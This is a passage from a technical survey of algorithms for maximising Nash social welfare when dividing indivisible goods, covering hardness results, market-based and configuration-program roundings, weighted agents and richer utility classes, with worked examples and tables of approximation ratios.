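| 1 and any larger whole number | Fast |
| 2 and any larger odd number | Fast |
| Two numbers without a common factor, both at least 3 | APX-hard |
| Any three different values | APX-hard |

The best allocation is easy to find when every good is worth either 1 or 1.5 to each person, which is equivalent to values of 2 and 3. Values of 1 and 1.2, equivalent to 5 and 6, make the problem hard. It is also hard with values of 0, 1 and 2, even though these only let people rate goods as "no", "yes" or "very much".

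The proof for values 0, 1 and 2 encodes a logic puzzle in which we must set variables to true or false to satisfy a list of clauses such as "*x* is true, or *y* is false, or *z* is true". Each variable appears twice as true and twice as false. For each variable *x*, the allocation problem has two agents who both value the same good, the shared good, at 2. The first agent also values two goods marked "*x* is true" at 1 each, and the second also values two goods marked "*x* is false" at 1 each. For both to reach a utility of 2, one must take the shared good and the other her two marked goods. If the first agent takes the shared good, the goods marked "*x* is true" are available to other agents.

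Each clause also has an agent, who values one good of her own at 1 and each marked good that would satisfy her clause at 1. Additional agents take the leftover goods. If some setting of the variables satisfies every clause, every agent can get a value of exactly 2. No allocation gives a higher product of values, because the goods are worth only 2 per agent in total. Otherwise, some clause agents get only 1 while others get 3, and each such pair multiplies the product by 3/4.

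When goods differ greatly in value, there are few close trade-offs, but finding the best allocation is still not always easy. *Easier, but Not Easy* (Aggarwal, Vaish and Yadav, 2026) studies utilities under which each good is worth more to an agent than all the goods she ranks below it put together. If two agents have identical values, the best allocation gives one the best good and the other everything else. But if their values differ, even a sensible greedy method can fail to find the best allocation.

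| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 | Good 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 10 | 4 | 2 | 1.9 |
| Agent 2 | 13 | 10 | 1.9 | 1 |

Handing out goods one at a time, each to the agent where it raises the product most, can miss the best allocation. Suppose agent 1 starts with good 1 and agent 2 with good 2, each worth 10 to its owner. Good 3 then goes to agent 1, since 12 × 10 is more than 10 × 11.9. Good 4 also goes to agent 1, for a final product of 13.9 × 10 = 139. Giving good 3 to agent 2 and good 4 to agent 1 would instead leave each agent with a value of 11.9, for a product of about 141.6.

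Aggarwal and colleagues found exact methods that are fast for any fixed number of agents if all agents rank the goods in the same order, or if each agent values each good at least twice as much as the next one on their own list. When the number of agents is not fixed, finding the exact optimum is NP-hard in both cases. Under the doubling condition, approximating it to within 0.04 per cent is also NP-hard.

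### The Spliddit solver

Hardness results describe the worst case, and a family dividing furniture rarely meets it. Caragiannis and colleagues built an exact solver for Spliddit.

The first step of the MNW rule is to find a largest set of agents who can all have positive utility. This is easy, because it only requires matching as many agents as possible with a different good that each of them wants. The rest is an integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Here, yes-or-no variables record who gets which good. Commercial software solves such programs well if the objective and constraints are linear, but the logarithm of a utility is not linear.

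Spliddit's 1,000 whole points per user offer a way round this. Every utility $u_i$ is a whole number from 1 to 1,000, so the program needs the logarithm to be right only at those numbers. It gives each agent one extra variable $W_i$, maximises the sum of these variables, and imposes

$$W_i \le \ln k + \big(\ln(k+1) - \ln k\big)(u_i - k), \qquad k = 1, 3, 5, \ldots, 999.$$

Each constraint is a straight line that meets the logarithm curve at $k$ and $k+1$. At a utility of 5, the line for $k=3$ allows $W_i$ up to 1.674, but the line for $k=5$ allows only 1.609, which is ln 5. The lowest line gives the correct logarithm at every whole number.

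A more obvious formulation, with a separate yes-or-no variable for each agent and each possible point total, failed to solve problems with five agents within a minute. The version with lines solved random problems with 50 agents and 150 goods in under 30 seconds, and every problem that Spliddit's users had created in under three seconds. One user had to divide an inheritance of about 1,400 goods with nine siblings, and the solver handles a problem of that size in roughly 15 seconds. These times are for an ordinary four-core computer. Computational hardness is therefore no reason for household users to accept an approximate solution, but it matters for much larger problems and for anyone who wants a guarantee about running time.

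### Why sharing the goods misleads

The usual way to approximate a hard problem is to solve an easier version that allows fractional answers, called a relaxation, and then turn the result into a valid answer to the original problem. The relaxation's optimum is at least as high as the true one, so an algorithm that comes close to the relaxation's optimum also comes close to the true optimum. The natural relaxation here treats the goods as divisible, which gives the Eisenberg–Gale program.

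It fails badly. Take *n* identical agents, one good worth *M* and $n-1$ goods worth 1. If the agents can share goods, each gets an equal part of the total. If they can't, one agent gets the big good and the others get one small good each. The ratio between the two geometric means is

$$\frac{(M+n-1)/n}{M^{1/n}},$$

which grows without limit as *M* rises.

| *M*, with ten agents | Geometric mean if goods are divisible | True optimum | Ratio |
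|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.9 | 1.58 | 6.9 |
| 10,000 | 1,001 | 2.51 | 398 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,001 | 3.98 | 25,119 |

Rounding the fractional solution cannot help, because no allocation of whole goods comes close to its value. In market terms, the agents spend almost all their money on shares of the big good, and the prices provide almost no information about how to divide the rest.

### A cap on spending

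Cole and Gkatzelis repaired the relaxation by changing the market so that the agents, who each have a budget of 1, may together spend at most 1 on any single good. If a good's price *p* is above 1, they can buy only the fraction $1/p$ of it, and the rest stays unsold.

In the example with ten agents and a good worth a million, the agents can now spend a total of only 1 on the big good, so at its price of a million they buy a millionth of it. The other 9 units of money go to the nine small goods, which cost 1 each.

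These prices give a much better upper bound on the true optimum. Rescale each agent's utilities so that a unit of money buys her at most one unit of utility. Nobody then values a good above its price. Suppose *h* goods cost more than 1. The agents spend *h* on these goods and $n-h$ on the cheap ones, so the cheap goods are worth at most $n-h$ in total to whoever gets them. The best conceivable outcome gives the *h* expensive goods to different agents and leaves a utility of 1 for each of the others, since cheap goods raise the product more in the hands of someone without an expensive good. No allocation can therefore have a geometric mean above

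$$\Big(\prod_{g:\,p_g>1} p_g\Big)^{1/n}.$$

In the example this is the tenth root of a million, 3.98, which is exactly the true optimum.

Turning the market outcome into a whole allocation starts with a link between each agent and every good she spends money on. The agents can always arrange their spending so that the links form no loops, which makes each connected group a tree. One agent in each tree is chosen as its root, so every good has one agent directly above it, its parent, and may have other agents below it. The goods are then assigned in three steps. First, each good with no agents below it goes to its parent. Second, each good that costs at most 1/2 also goes to its parent. Third, each agent gets at most one of the remaining goods she is linked to, in the combination that makes the product highest.

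Cole and Gkatzelis proved a ratio of about 2.889 for this method, and *Convex Program Duality, Fisher Markets, and Nash Social Welfare* lowered it to 2. Feng and colleagues have since shown that a different rounding of the same market solution achieves $e^{1/e} \approx 1.445$. They also completed the proof that this is the relaxation's exact integrality gap, the largest possible ratio between its optimum and the true one, so no one can prove a better ratio by comparing allocations with the capped market alone.

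Anari, Oveis Gharan, Saberi and Singh took a different early approach and reached a ratio of *e*, about 2.718. They give each good *g* to agent *i* at random, with probability $x_{ig}$. The expected product of utilities then equals the sum of certain coefficients in the polynomial

$$\prod_{i=1}^n \Big(\sum_g x_{ig}\,v_i(g)\,y_g\Big),$$

namely those of the terms in which no variable $y_g$ appears twice. Polynomials of this form are "real stable", a property that keeps those coefficients from being too small, and the right probabilities come from a convex program. A simple case shows where the *e* comes from. If *n* agents value *n* goods at 1 each and every good goes to a random agent, the expected product is $n!/n^n$. For ten agents its tenth root is 0.45, and for large *n* it approaches $1/e$. The best allocation, one good each, has a geometric mean of 1.

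### Prices and the number 1.445

Barman, Krishnamurthy and Vaish achieved an approximation factor of $e^{1/e}$ in 2018 without ever dividing a good. Chakraborty and colleagues later adapted their price-based procedure to unequal entitlements. It starts by giving each good to the agent who values it most, at a price equal to that value. Goods then move from high spenders to low spenders, always to agents for whom they are the best value for money, until no agent's bundle, without its most expensive good, costs more than another agent's full bundle.

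In the earlier case, agent 1 values three goods at 5, 5 and 0, and agent 2 values them at 4, 4 and 2. Agent 1 starts with the first two goods, priced at 5 each, and agent 2 starts with the third, priced at 2. Agent 1's bundle still costs 5 after one good is removed, which is more than the 2 that agent 2's bundle costs. Good 3 gives agent 2 one unit of value per unit of money, and the other two give 0.8, so the method raises the price of good 3 to 2.5, where all three give 0.8. Good 1 can now move to agent 2. The bundles then cost 5 and 7.5, and the method stops because agent 2's bundle without good 1 costs 2.5, less than agent 1's 5. The utilities are (5, 6), and their product, 30, is the highest possible.

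The analysis first rescales utilities as in the capped market, so that no agent values a good above its price and each agent values her own goods at exactly their prices. For agent 2, this means multiplying by 1.25. It then replaces the real agents with *n* identical agents who value every good at its price. The method's allocation gives the identical agents the same utilities as the real ones, and it is EF1 for them. Any other allocation gives them at least as much as it gives the real agents, so their highest possible product of utilities is at least the real optimum. The method's allocation therefore falls short of the optimum by no larger a factor than an EF1 allocation can when all agents are identical.

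Feng and colleagues give a short proof of how far an EF1 allocation's product of utilities can fall below the best possible one. They scale values so that the worst-off agent in the EF1 allocation has a utility of 1. By EF1, every bundle without its largest good is then worth at most 1. In each bundle, they break goods worth exactly 1 into tiny pieces, starting with the smaller goods, so that at most part of the largest good is left unbroken. This does not change the EF1 allocation's product and cannot lower the best possible one. The best allocation now gives the large unbroken parts to different agents and divides the pieces, worth *n* in total, among the agents with the least utility.

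The loss is greatest when a share *s* of the agents have nothing but pieces and everyone else has a remnant of enormous value. Under the EF1 allocation, these poorer agents get 1 each. In the best allocation they share all the pieces and get $1/s$ each, while the others hardly notice losing theirs. The ratio of the geometric means is therefore

$$\Big(\frac1s\Big)^{s} = x^{1/x}, \qquad x = \frac1s.$$

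This reaches its maximum of $e^{1/e}$ at $x = e$, when about 37 per cent of the agents have no large good.

An example with 19 agents comes very close to this limit. Suppose they share 12 goods worth a million each and 133 goods worth 1 each. Giving everyone seven small goods, and twelve of them a large good as well, is EF1 because the bundles are equal once the large goods are removed. The product is highest when twelve agents get one large good each and the other seven get 19 small goods each. The ratio of the two geometric means is $(19/7)^{7/19} \approx 1.4447$, which matches $e^{1/e}$ to four decimals. The seven agents without a large good could reasonably complain about the first allocation, even though it is EF1.

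In July 2026 Viswanathan obtained a ratio below $e^{1/e}$ by a small constant, the first improvement in eight years. The new ratio is still far above 1.076, below which approximation is known to be hard.

### A high product with envy

A guarantee about the geometric mean of utilities protects each agent less as the number of agents grows. Suppose 100 agents share 200 identical goods. The best allocation gives each agent two. If one agent instead gets three and another gets one, the geometric mean is only 0.3 per cent lower, yet the agent with one good envies the agent with three even after we remove a good from the larger bundle. With 100 agents, an approximation ratio of 1.445 would in principle allow an algorithm to cut one agent's utility to about 1/10^16 of what the best allocation gives her, while everyone else keeps theirs.

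Spliddit's solver avoids this by computing the true optimum, and a small error would still leave the allocation EF1. If an allocation violates EF1, moving one good between two agents would raise the product of their utilities. With whole points, that product is a whole number no higher than a million, so the move raises it by at least one part in a million. An allocation is therefore EF1 if the logarithm of the product of all agents' utilities is within a millionth of the maximum, however many agents there are.

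The same arithmetic shows that we can make an approximate allocation EF1 by moving single goods between agents until no move raises the product. If the starting allocation has a ratio of at most 1.445, the logarithm of its product is at most 0.37*n* below the maximum. Each move raises the logarithm by at least a millionth, so for ten agents the process ends after at most 3.7 million moves. The final product is at least as high as the starting one, but the allocation may not be Pareto optimal, since two agents might still gain from swapping goods.

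With exact values, the method of Barman, Krishnamurthy and Vaish guarantees EF1, Pareto optimality and a ratio of 1.445, but its running time may grow with the size of those values. Rounding the values slightly first makes the method fast in every case, but EF1 then holds only approximately, with a small error. *Improving Nash Social Welfare Approximations* gives an algorithm whose number of steps does not depend on the values. It rounds a market equilibrium to an allocation that is Pareto optimal and PROP1, with a ratio of 2, and gives each agent at least $1/(2n)$ of her maximin share. PROP1 is weaker than EF1, and for ten agents the algorithm guarantees 5 per cent of the maximin share, while the true optimum guarantees about 28 per cent.

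## Algorithms for unequal weights and richer utilities

For equal weights, an algorithm with an approximation ratio of 1.445 existed by 2018. For unequal weights, no known algorithm had a ratio independent of the number of agents until 2024, because the market-based methods depend on every agent having the same budget. The relaxation behind the 2024 result also works for many non-additive utilities.

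### Why the capped market fails

In the capped market, the agents together may spend at most 1, one agent's whole budget, on any good. The cap separates expensive goods, each enough for one agent, from cheap goods that can be treated as divisible. With unequal weights there is no such dividing line. If Ana's budget is 0.9 and Ben's is 0.1, a good priced at 0.5 takes up just over half of Ana's budget but costs five times what Ben has. Feng and colleagues explain that the capped market works only for equal weights because the goods have to split into expensive and cheap in the same way for every agent.

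*Approximation Algorithms for the Weighted Nash Social Welfare* (Brown, Laddha and colleagues, 2024) caps the fractions of budgets spent on each good instead of the amounts of money. If $b_{ig}$ is the fraction of agent *i*'s budget spent on good *g*, the sum of $b_{ig}$ over all agents must be at most 1 for each good. This leads to two programs, one convex and one not, which coincide when the weights are equal.

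A computer can solve the convex program efficiently, but its optimum can be far too high. Suppose 100 agents share 100 identical goods worth 1 each, and one agent has a weight of 0.99. The weighted geometric mean is positive only if every agent gets one good, so its highest possible value is 1. In the convex program, every agent can spend a hundredth of her budget on each good, which respects the cap. The heavy agent buys 99 per cent of every good, as if the goods were divisible, and the program's optimum is about 90. The non-convex program gives the correct answer of 1, but Brown and colleagues have no efficient way to solve it.

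Their algorithm therefore uses both. It solves the convex program, then adjusts the solution until the links between agents and goods form no loops, without lowering its value in the non-convex program. It then assigns whole goods by Cole and Gkatzelis's method. The values of any solution in the two programs differ by at most

$$D(w) = \sum_{i=1}^n w_i \ln (n w_i)$$

on the logarithmic scale. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the weights from equal weights. It is zero when every weight is $1/n$ and grows as the weights become more uneven. The algorithm can lose this amount twice, once in passing between the programs and once in the rounding, so its ratio is

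$$5\,e^{2D(w)}.$$

*Approximating Nash Social Welfare by Matching and Local Search* (Garg, Husić and colleagues, 2022) gives an older bound, a ratio of about $e(\omega+2)$, where $\omega$ is the largest weight divided by the average weight. The table compares the two bounds for 100 agents when one agent has the weight shown and the others share the rest equally.

| Largest weight | Divergence $D$ | Ratio, 2022 | Ratio, 2024 |
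|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.43 | 60 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 1.61 | 141 | 126 |
| 0.99 | 4.50 | 275 | 41,000 |

The 2024 bound is much better when weights are moderately uneven and much worse when one agent has nearly all the weight. Neither bound is useful in the last row.

### A probability for every bundle

Feng and Li (2025), in *A Note on Approximating Weighted Nash Social Welfare with Additive Valuations*, dispensed with the market. Their relaxation, the configuration linear program, has a variable $y_{i,S}$ for every agent *i* and every bundle *S*, which we can read as the probability that *i* gets exactly *S*:

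$$\max \sum_{i,S} w_i\, y_{i,S} \ln v_i(S) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_S y_{i,S} = 1 \ \text{ for each } i, \quad \sum_{i}\sum_{S \ni g} y_{i,S} \le 1 \ \text{ for each } g, \quad y_{i,S} \ge 0.$$

Each agent's probabilities sum to 1, and for each good, the probabilities of all bundles containing it sum to at most 1 across agents. The objective is linear in the probabilities because $\ln v_i(S)$ is a fixed number for each bundle. An ordinary allocation is a solution in which every probability is 0 or 1, so the program's optimum is at least the logarithm of the best weighted Nash welfare.

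The program does not allow an agent to hold 99 per cent of a good. In the example with 100 identical goods, any bundle of positive value contains at least one whole good. There is only one good per agent, so every agent gets a single good with certainty. The program's value is therefore 1, whatever the weights. The program is also exact for ten agents who share one good worth a million and nine worth 1. Each agent gets the large good with probability 1/10 and a small one otherwise, which gives a geometric mean of 3.98.

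With thirty goods, the program has over a billion variables per agent, too many to write out. Feng and Li solve it through its dual, which attaches a price to each good. Their method only needs to check whether, at the current prices, there is an agent *i* and a bundle *S* for which $w_i \ln v_i(S)$ minus the price of *S* exceeds a given limit. To find such a bundle, they try each good in turn as the most valuable one in it, round the values of the others down to multiples of a small unit, and compute the cheapest way to reach each possible total. The solution has few enough positive probabilities to list, and its value can be made arbitrarily close to the optimum.

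### From probabilities to whole goods

An example with four agents shows how Feng and Li turn the probabilities into an allocation. Two want a house, two want a boat, and each small good is valuable to one agent from each pair.

| | House | Boat | Desk | Lamp | Rug | Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 2 | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Agent 3 | 0 | 1,000,000 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
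| Agent 4 | 0 | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With equal weights, the program's best solution gives each agent a 1/2 probability of getting the large good she wants, and otherwise she gets both of her small goods. Agent 1, for example, gets either the house or both the desk and the lamp.

The algorithm now ignores the bundles and records only how much of each good an agent has. Agent 1 has half of the house, half of the desk and half of the lamp. It sorts these by their value to her and cuts the list into groups that each contain one unit of goods, except perhaps the last. Agent 1's first group is half the house and half the desk, and her second is half the lamp. The algorithm groups the other agents' goods in the same way, breaking ties in the order of the table's columns.

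Finally, the algorithm matches groups to whole goods. Every full group gets exactly one of its goods, an incomplete last group gets at most one, and the probability that a group gets a good equals the fraction of that good in the group. This is always possible because any fractional matching is an average of whole ones. Here the average needs only two matchings, each with probability 1/2. In the first, agent 1 gets the house and the lamp, agent 2 the rug and the mirror, agent 3 the desk, and agent 4 the boat. In the second, agent 1 gets the desk, agent 2 the house, agent 3 the boat and the rug, and agent 4 the lamp and the mirror. Both are optimal. The algorithm computes all the matchings in the average and keeps the best.

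The groups guarantee that every agent who should have at least one good gets one. If we drew each good's owner independently, agent 1 would get nothing with probability 1/8, and the score would then be zero.

### Why the ratio is 1.445 again

Feng and Li bound the loss separately for each agent. Agent 1 in the example can be pictured as two copies of herself dividing one house, one desk and one lamp. The program puts half its probability on the house and half on the desk and lamp together, which corresponds to giving one copy the house and the other the desk and lamp. The random matching corresponds to giving one copy the house and lamp and the other the desk.

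This second division is EF1, because the two bundles are worth the same without the house. To prove the general case, we make enough copies of an agent that each probability corresponds to a whole number of copies. Every copy gets one good from each full group and at most one from the last. Each good in a group is worth at least as much as any good in the next group. So if we remove the best good from one copy's bundle, the other copy's first good is worth at least as much as the second good in that bundle, and so on down the list.

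Barman, Krishnamurthy and Vaish had proved that, for identical agents, the best geometric mean is at most $e^{1/e}$ times that of any EF1 allocation. The random matching therefore lowers the expected logarithm of each agent's utility by at most $1/e$ from its value in the program. The weights sum to 1, so the weighted average of these losses is also at most $1/e$, whatever the weights. This gives a ratio of $e^{1/e} \approx 1.445$, plus an arbitrarily small error. In the example, agent 1 loses $\tfrac12 \ln 2 \approx 0.35$, just under the limit of $1/e \approx 0.37$.

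As with equal weights, the ratio alone guarantees a single agent very little. An agent with a weight of 0.1 could get a fortieth of what the best allocation gives her. The random version of the algorithm protects individual agents better, because the limit of $1/e$ applies to every agent however small her weight. Keeping only the matching with the highest score loses this protection. Someone who cares about agents with small weights might therefore prefer the random version, although the protection depends on how much the program's solution gives each agent.

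### A smaller program

In April 2026 Feng and colleagues found a program that achieves the same ratio without the enormous number of bundles. It treats only the most valuable unit of each agent's fractional goods as indivisible and the rest as divisible.

For agent 1, the most valuable unit is half the house and half the desk. We can draw it as two columns, each half a unit wide, with heights of a million and 1. The remaining half of the lamp is worth 1/2 to her. Feng and colleagues treat this value as water and pour it into the drawing. It settles on the lower column and raises it from 1 to 2. The average logarithm of the two heights is

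$$\tfrac12 \ln 1{,}000{,}000 + \tfrac12 \ln 2,$$

which is what the configuration program gives her too. In general, if agent *i* has the fraction $x_{ig}$ of each good, the water level *h* satisfies

$$\sum_g \min\{v_i(g), h\}\, x_{ig} = h,$$

and her term in the objective is

$$f_i = \ln h + \sum_{g:\, v_i(g) > h} x_{ig} \ln \frac{v_i(g)}{h}.$$

This can be higher than her term in the configuration program, since it allows more division. The guarantee still holds because the loss is at most $1/e$ even when we compare the matching with this higher target.

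The function $f_i$ is also the minimum of a family of linear functions, one for each possible level *h*, so a linear program can impose one constraint for each level on a grid. If the levels rise in steps of 1 per cent, an agent who spreads 1,000 whole points over the goods needs about 700 constraints, which standard software can handle. The grid lowers the final score by at most another 1 per cent. With equal weights, this program has the same optimum as the capped market, and the goods above the water level are those with prices above 1.

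### Equal weights are slightly easier

In the example with the house and the boat, the program's geometric mean with equal weights is about 1,414, while the best allocation reaches only 1,189. The program lets agents have both of their small goods whenever they miss out on a large one. In any real allocation, one agent misses the house and another misses the boat, and these two always want one small good in common, so one of them gets only one good. The ratio of the two values is $2^{1/4} \approx 1.189$, and Bei, Feng and colleagues (2025) show in *Nash Social Welfare with Submodular Valuations* that the program's gap for equal weights is at least that large.

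Unequal weights allow a larger gap. Suppose agents 1 and 2 have the same values as before and nearly all the weight, while agent 3 now wants only the desk and the lamp and agent 4 only the rug and the mirror. The program still gives agents 1 and 2 both of their small goods whenever they miss the house. In any real allocation, agents 3 and 4 need one small good each, so whoever misses the house gets only one, and the ratio rises to $2^{1/2} \approx 1.414$. In the general construction of Bei and colleagues, *h* heavy agents compete for *k* large goods. Each heavy agent also wants *h* small goods of her own, but *k* light agents need one of these each. The program gives a heavy agent all *h* of her small goods when she misses out on a large one, while a real allocation leaves her $h-k$. As the large goods become more valuable and the light agents' weights shrink, the ratio approaches

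$$\Big(\frac{h}{h-k}\Big)^{(h-k)/h}.$$

With 19 heavy agents and 12 large goods, this is 1.4447, and with larger numbers it gets arbitrarily close to $e^{1/e} \approx 1.445$. No proof that compares allocations with the configuration program can therefore give a ratio better than $e^{1/e}$ for arbitrary weights.

Viswanathan showed in July 2026 that one can improve on the factor of 1.445 when weights are equal. He first examined when Feng and Li's analysis is tight. An agent loses the full $1/e$ only if she has large goods with a total probability of $1-1/e$, about 63 per cent, and all her other goods are worth far less. If a sizeable share of the agents do not fit this description, the ordinary rounding already does better than 1.445 on average.

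In the remaining case, almost every agent fits the description. If many goods are large for one agent and small for another who also holds part of them, moving some of these goods to the first agent helps her much more than it hurts the second. Otherwise, nearly all agents agree on which goods are large, and Viswanathan first assigns those goods at random, with the probabilities from the program. Agents who get a large good then give their small goods to those who did not.

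The earlier example shows the gain, with 19 identical agents who have seven small goods each, twelve of whom also have a large good. Those twelve hardly need their 84 small goods. Giving these to the other seven agents raises each of them from 7 to 19 small goods and makes the allocation optimal.

The full proof is much harder, because a few agents may not fit the description and a few goods may be large for some agents and small for others. Earlier work on a similar problem with budgets could drop such exceptions, but under Nash welfare, dropping one agent could make the product zero. Viswanathan instead rounds the large goods only partly, until most agents have either almost a whole large good or almost none.

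Reallocation does not help in Bei and colleagues' example with heavy and light agents. Light agents hold the small goods that a heavy agent lacks, and they have nothing else. When all weights are equal, these light agents make up a large share of the average, and they lose nothing.

The improvement for equal weights is too small to matter in practice. Viswanathan sets the tolerance for deciding whether agents fit the worst case at $10^{-10}$. The result matters because it proves that a factor below 1.445 is possible for equal weights, and that the configuration program has a strictly smaller gap in this case than the capped market, whose gap is exactly 1.445. The program's gap for equal weights lies between 1.189 and just under 1.445, so a substantially better algorithm may exist.

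### Three wider classes of utilities

Submodular utilities extend additive ones by allowing for diminishing returns. Two still wider classes appear in work on algorithms.

A utility is XOS if it is the maximum of several additive functions. Suppose a hiker can go either camping or skiing. A tent and a stove are worth 1 each for camping, skis and boots are worth 1 each for skiing, and a bundle is worth as much as the better trip it allows. Boots add nothing if she has only a tent, but they add 1 if she has a tent and skis. Her utility is XOS, but it is not submodular because the boots add more to the larger bundle.

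A utility is subadditive if two bundles together are never worth more than the sum of their separate values:

$$v(S \cup T) \le v(S) + v(T).$$

Every additive utility is submodular, every submodular utility is XOS, and every XOS utility is subadditive. Some subadditive utilities are not XOS. For example, suppose any one or two of three goods are worth 1 and all three are worth 2. This utility is subadditive, but it is not XOS because an XOS utility is a maximum of additive functions, and any additive function that gives all three goods a value of 2 must give some pair more than 1.

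None of these classes allows items to be worth more together than apart, as a left shoe and a right shoe are. For such utilities, *NP-Hardness of Approximating Nash Social Welfare with Supermodular Valuations* (2025) shows that no polynomial-time algorithm can even approximate the optimum unless P = NP. The proof builds an allocation problem from a network so that a good enough allocation reveals the smallest set of nodes touching every link, which is NP-hard to find.

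There are too many bundles to list the value of each, so algorithms learn about utilities through queries. A value query returns an agent's value for one bundle. A demand query returns the bundle she would buy at given prices for the goods. If the tent and the stove cost 0.4 each and the skis and boots cost 0.7 each, the hiker would buy the tent and the stove, for a surplus of 1.2. An XOS query returns an additive function, such as the one for camping, that gives a chosen bundle its value.

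The approximation ratio an algorithm can achieve depends heavily on the kind of query it uses. According to Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Santa Claus and Weighted Nash Social Welfare with Subadditive Valuations*, earlier work achieved a ratio proportional to *n* for subadditive utilities with value queries alone, and showed that a substantially better ratio requires exponentially many value queries, even for XOS utilities and equal weights. Demand queries are at least as powerful, because an algorithm can use them to work out the answers to value queries.

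### Submodular utilities

*A constant-factor approximation algorithm for Nash Social Welfare with submodular valuations* (Li and Vondrák, 2021) gave the first constant ratio for equal weights, 380. Garg and colleagues reduced it to about 4 with a much simpler method. The method first matches each agent to one good so that the product of their values is as high as possible, and sets these goods aside. It then divides the other goods arbitrarily and moves one good at a time between agents as long as a move noticeably raises the product of their utilities. For this product, it adds to each agent's utility her value for her favourite among the goods not set aside, so that nobody starts at zero. Finally, it matches the goods it set aside to agents afresh. With a ratio of about 8, Garg and colleagues can also guarantee that each agent values her own bundle at least half as much as any other agent's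 bundle with any one good removed.

With unequal weights, their approximation ratio grows with the largest weight. *Constant Approximation for Weighted Nash Social Welfare with Submodular Valuations* (Feng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used the configuration program to obtain the first constant ratio for arbitrary weights, 233. Bei and colleagues lowered it to 3.56, which also improves on the ratio of 4 for equal weights.

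The program is harder to solve for submodular utilities because finding the best bundle at given prices is also hard. Bei and colleagues solve the program approximately, with an error that affects only the small goods in a bundle, by a factor of at most $e/(e-1) \approx 1.582$. They then replace the utility within each bundle with an additive function, which lets them round the solution using a matching, as Feng and Li do. The analysis that leads to 3.56 is partly computer-assisted.

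Garg, Kulkarni and Kulkarni proved in *Approximating Nash Social Welfare under Submodular Valuations through (Un)Matchings* (2019) that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve an approximation factor below 1.582 for submodular valuations, even with a fixed number of agents. Bei and colleagues prove a slightly higher limit of $2^{\ln 2} \approx 1.617$ for the configuration program when the weights are unequal.

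Their example resembles the additive one with heavy and light agents. Ten heavy agents compete for three large goods. Each also has a field, cut into ten equal pieces in seven different ways, which makes seventy small goods. A bundle of pieces is worth the area it covers. For each field, nine light agents each need a piece from every cut, so only one piece per cut remains for the heavy agent. Because the cuts cross each other, these seven pieces overlap and cover only 52 per cent of the field. The program instead gives a heavy agent a large good with probability 0.3 and otherwise all ten pieces of a single cut, which cover the whole field. The ratio is $(1/0.52)^{0.7} \approx 1.58$, and larger versions approach 1.617.

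### Subadditive utilities

With equal weights, Nash social welfare can be approximated within a constant factor even when utilities are subadditive. Dobzinski, Li, Rubinstein and Vondrák proved this in *A constant factor approximation for Nash social welfare with subadditive valuations* (2023), using demand queries. They reduce the problem to one about the sum of utilities, for which good relaxations and rounding methods already existed.

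With unequal weights, the ratio has to depend on how uneven the weights are, at least for any method based on the configuration program. In November 2026 Chen and colleagues gave an algorithm whose ratio is at most a constant times

$$\Gamma(w) = e^{D(w)/2} = \prod_{i=1}^n (n w_i)^{w_i/2},$$

where $D(w)$ is the divergence in the 2024 formula for additive utilities. This factor is 1 for equal weights and never exceeds $\sqrt n$. Suppose one of 100 agents has a weight of 0.99 and the others share the remaining 0.01. The product is then

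$$\Gamma(w) = 99^{0.99/2} \times \Big(\frac{1}{99}\Big)^{0.01/2} = 99^{0.49} \approx 9.5.$$

For these weights, the 2024 formula gives $5\,\Gamma(w)^4$, or about 41,000, although it covers only additive utilities. The new result's advantage may be somewhat smaller than the gap between 9.5 and 41,000, because the constant that multiplies 9.5 may be large. For moderately uneven weights, the factor of 9.5 falls to 1.2 if the heaviest of the 100 agents has a weight of 0.2, and to 2.2 if she has a weight of 0.5.

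The algorithm splits each bundle in the program's solution into its most valuable good and the rest. It matches the most valuable goods to agents at random, and separately rounds the remaining goods into bundles that do not overlap. If a good is assigned in both steps, the algorithm removes it from the second, so the agent who received it there loses part of her bundle.

Chen and colleagues bound this loss using the ratio of each agent's value in the program to her value after the removals. The squares of these ratios, averaged over the random choices and summed over all agents, come to at most 196*n*. The average square per agent is therefore at most 196, which means a constant loss when weights are equal. But the bound allows one agent's ratio to be of order $\sqrt n$, and if she has nearly all the weight, the loss in the score could be of that order too.

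The program can be that far off. Take 100 goods in ten rows of ten. Agent 1, with a weight of 0.99, values a bundle at the largest number of goods it contains from a single row, divided by ten. This utility is XOS, with one additive function per row. Each row also has nine agents who want any one good from it, and nine more agents each want a separate good that no one else wants. Any allocation with a positive score gives nine goods in every row to that row's nine agents, so agent 1 gets at most one good per row and a utility of at most 0.1. The program can give her each complete row with probability 1/10, so her utility is always 1, while each row's nine agents share the rest of it. The program therefore overstates the optimum by a factor of $10^{0.99} \approx 9.8$. With equal weights, the factor would be $10^{0.01}$, or about 1.02.

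Chen and colleagues show that no algorithm can do much better with a reasonable number of queries, even if it uses another relaxation. They alter the example so that agent 1 also values one secret combination of goods, with one good from each row. Allocating it to her gives her a high utility without depriving anyone else. An algorithm whose number of queries is polynomial in *n* almost never discovers the combination, even if it can use value, demand and XOS queries together. Its ratio is therefore at least a constant times $\Gamma(w)/\sqrt{\ln n}$. This bound holds however much the algorithm computes between queries, so it does not depend on P ≠ NP. For nearly equal weights the bound is below 1, so it rules out no approximation ratio.

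For submodular utilities, the configuration program overstates the optimum by a factor of at most 3.45 for every choice of weights, so uneven weights cause serious difficulty only for utilities outside that class. Maximising the minimum utility is already hard with additive utilities, where the corresponding configuration program can be off by a factor of order $\sqrt n$. An algorithm by Chen and colleagues matches that factor, and other methods do better only when the number of goods is not too large compared with the number of agents. By this standard, the product of utilities is much easier to approximate than the minimum, though both favour the worst-off.

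The table gives the best ratios for fast algorithms, ignoring arbitrarily small errors. Viswanathan derived the limit of 1.076 for additive utilities from the unique games conjecture; without the conjecture, the limit would be 1.069. Since OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture in October 2026, the 1.076 limit, like the one for submodular utilities, assumes only P ≠ NP. The other limits come from counting the queries an algorithm makes.

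| Utilities | Weights | Best ratio | No fast algorithm can get below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | Equal | Slightly under 1.445 | 1.076 |
| Additive | Any | 1.445 | 1.076 |
| Submodular | Equal or any | 3.56 | 1.582 |
| XOS | Equal | A constant | 1.582 |
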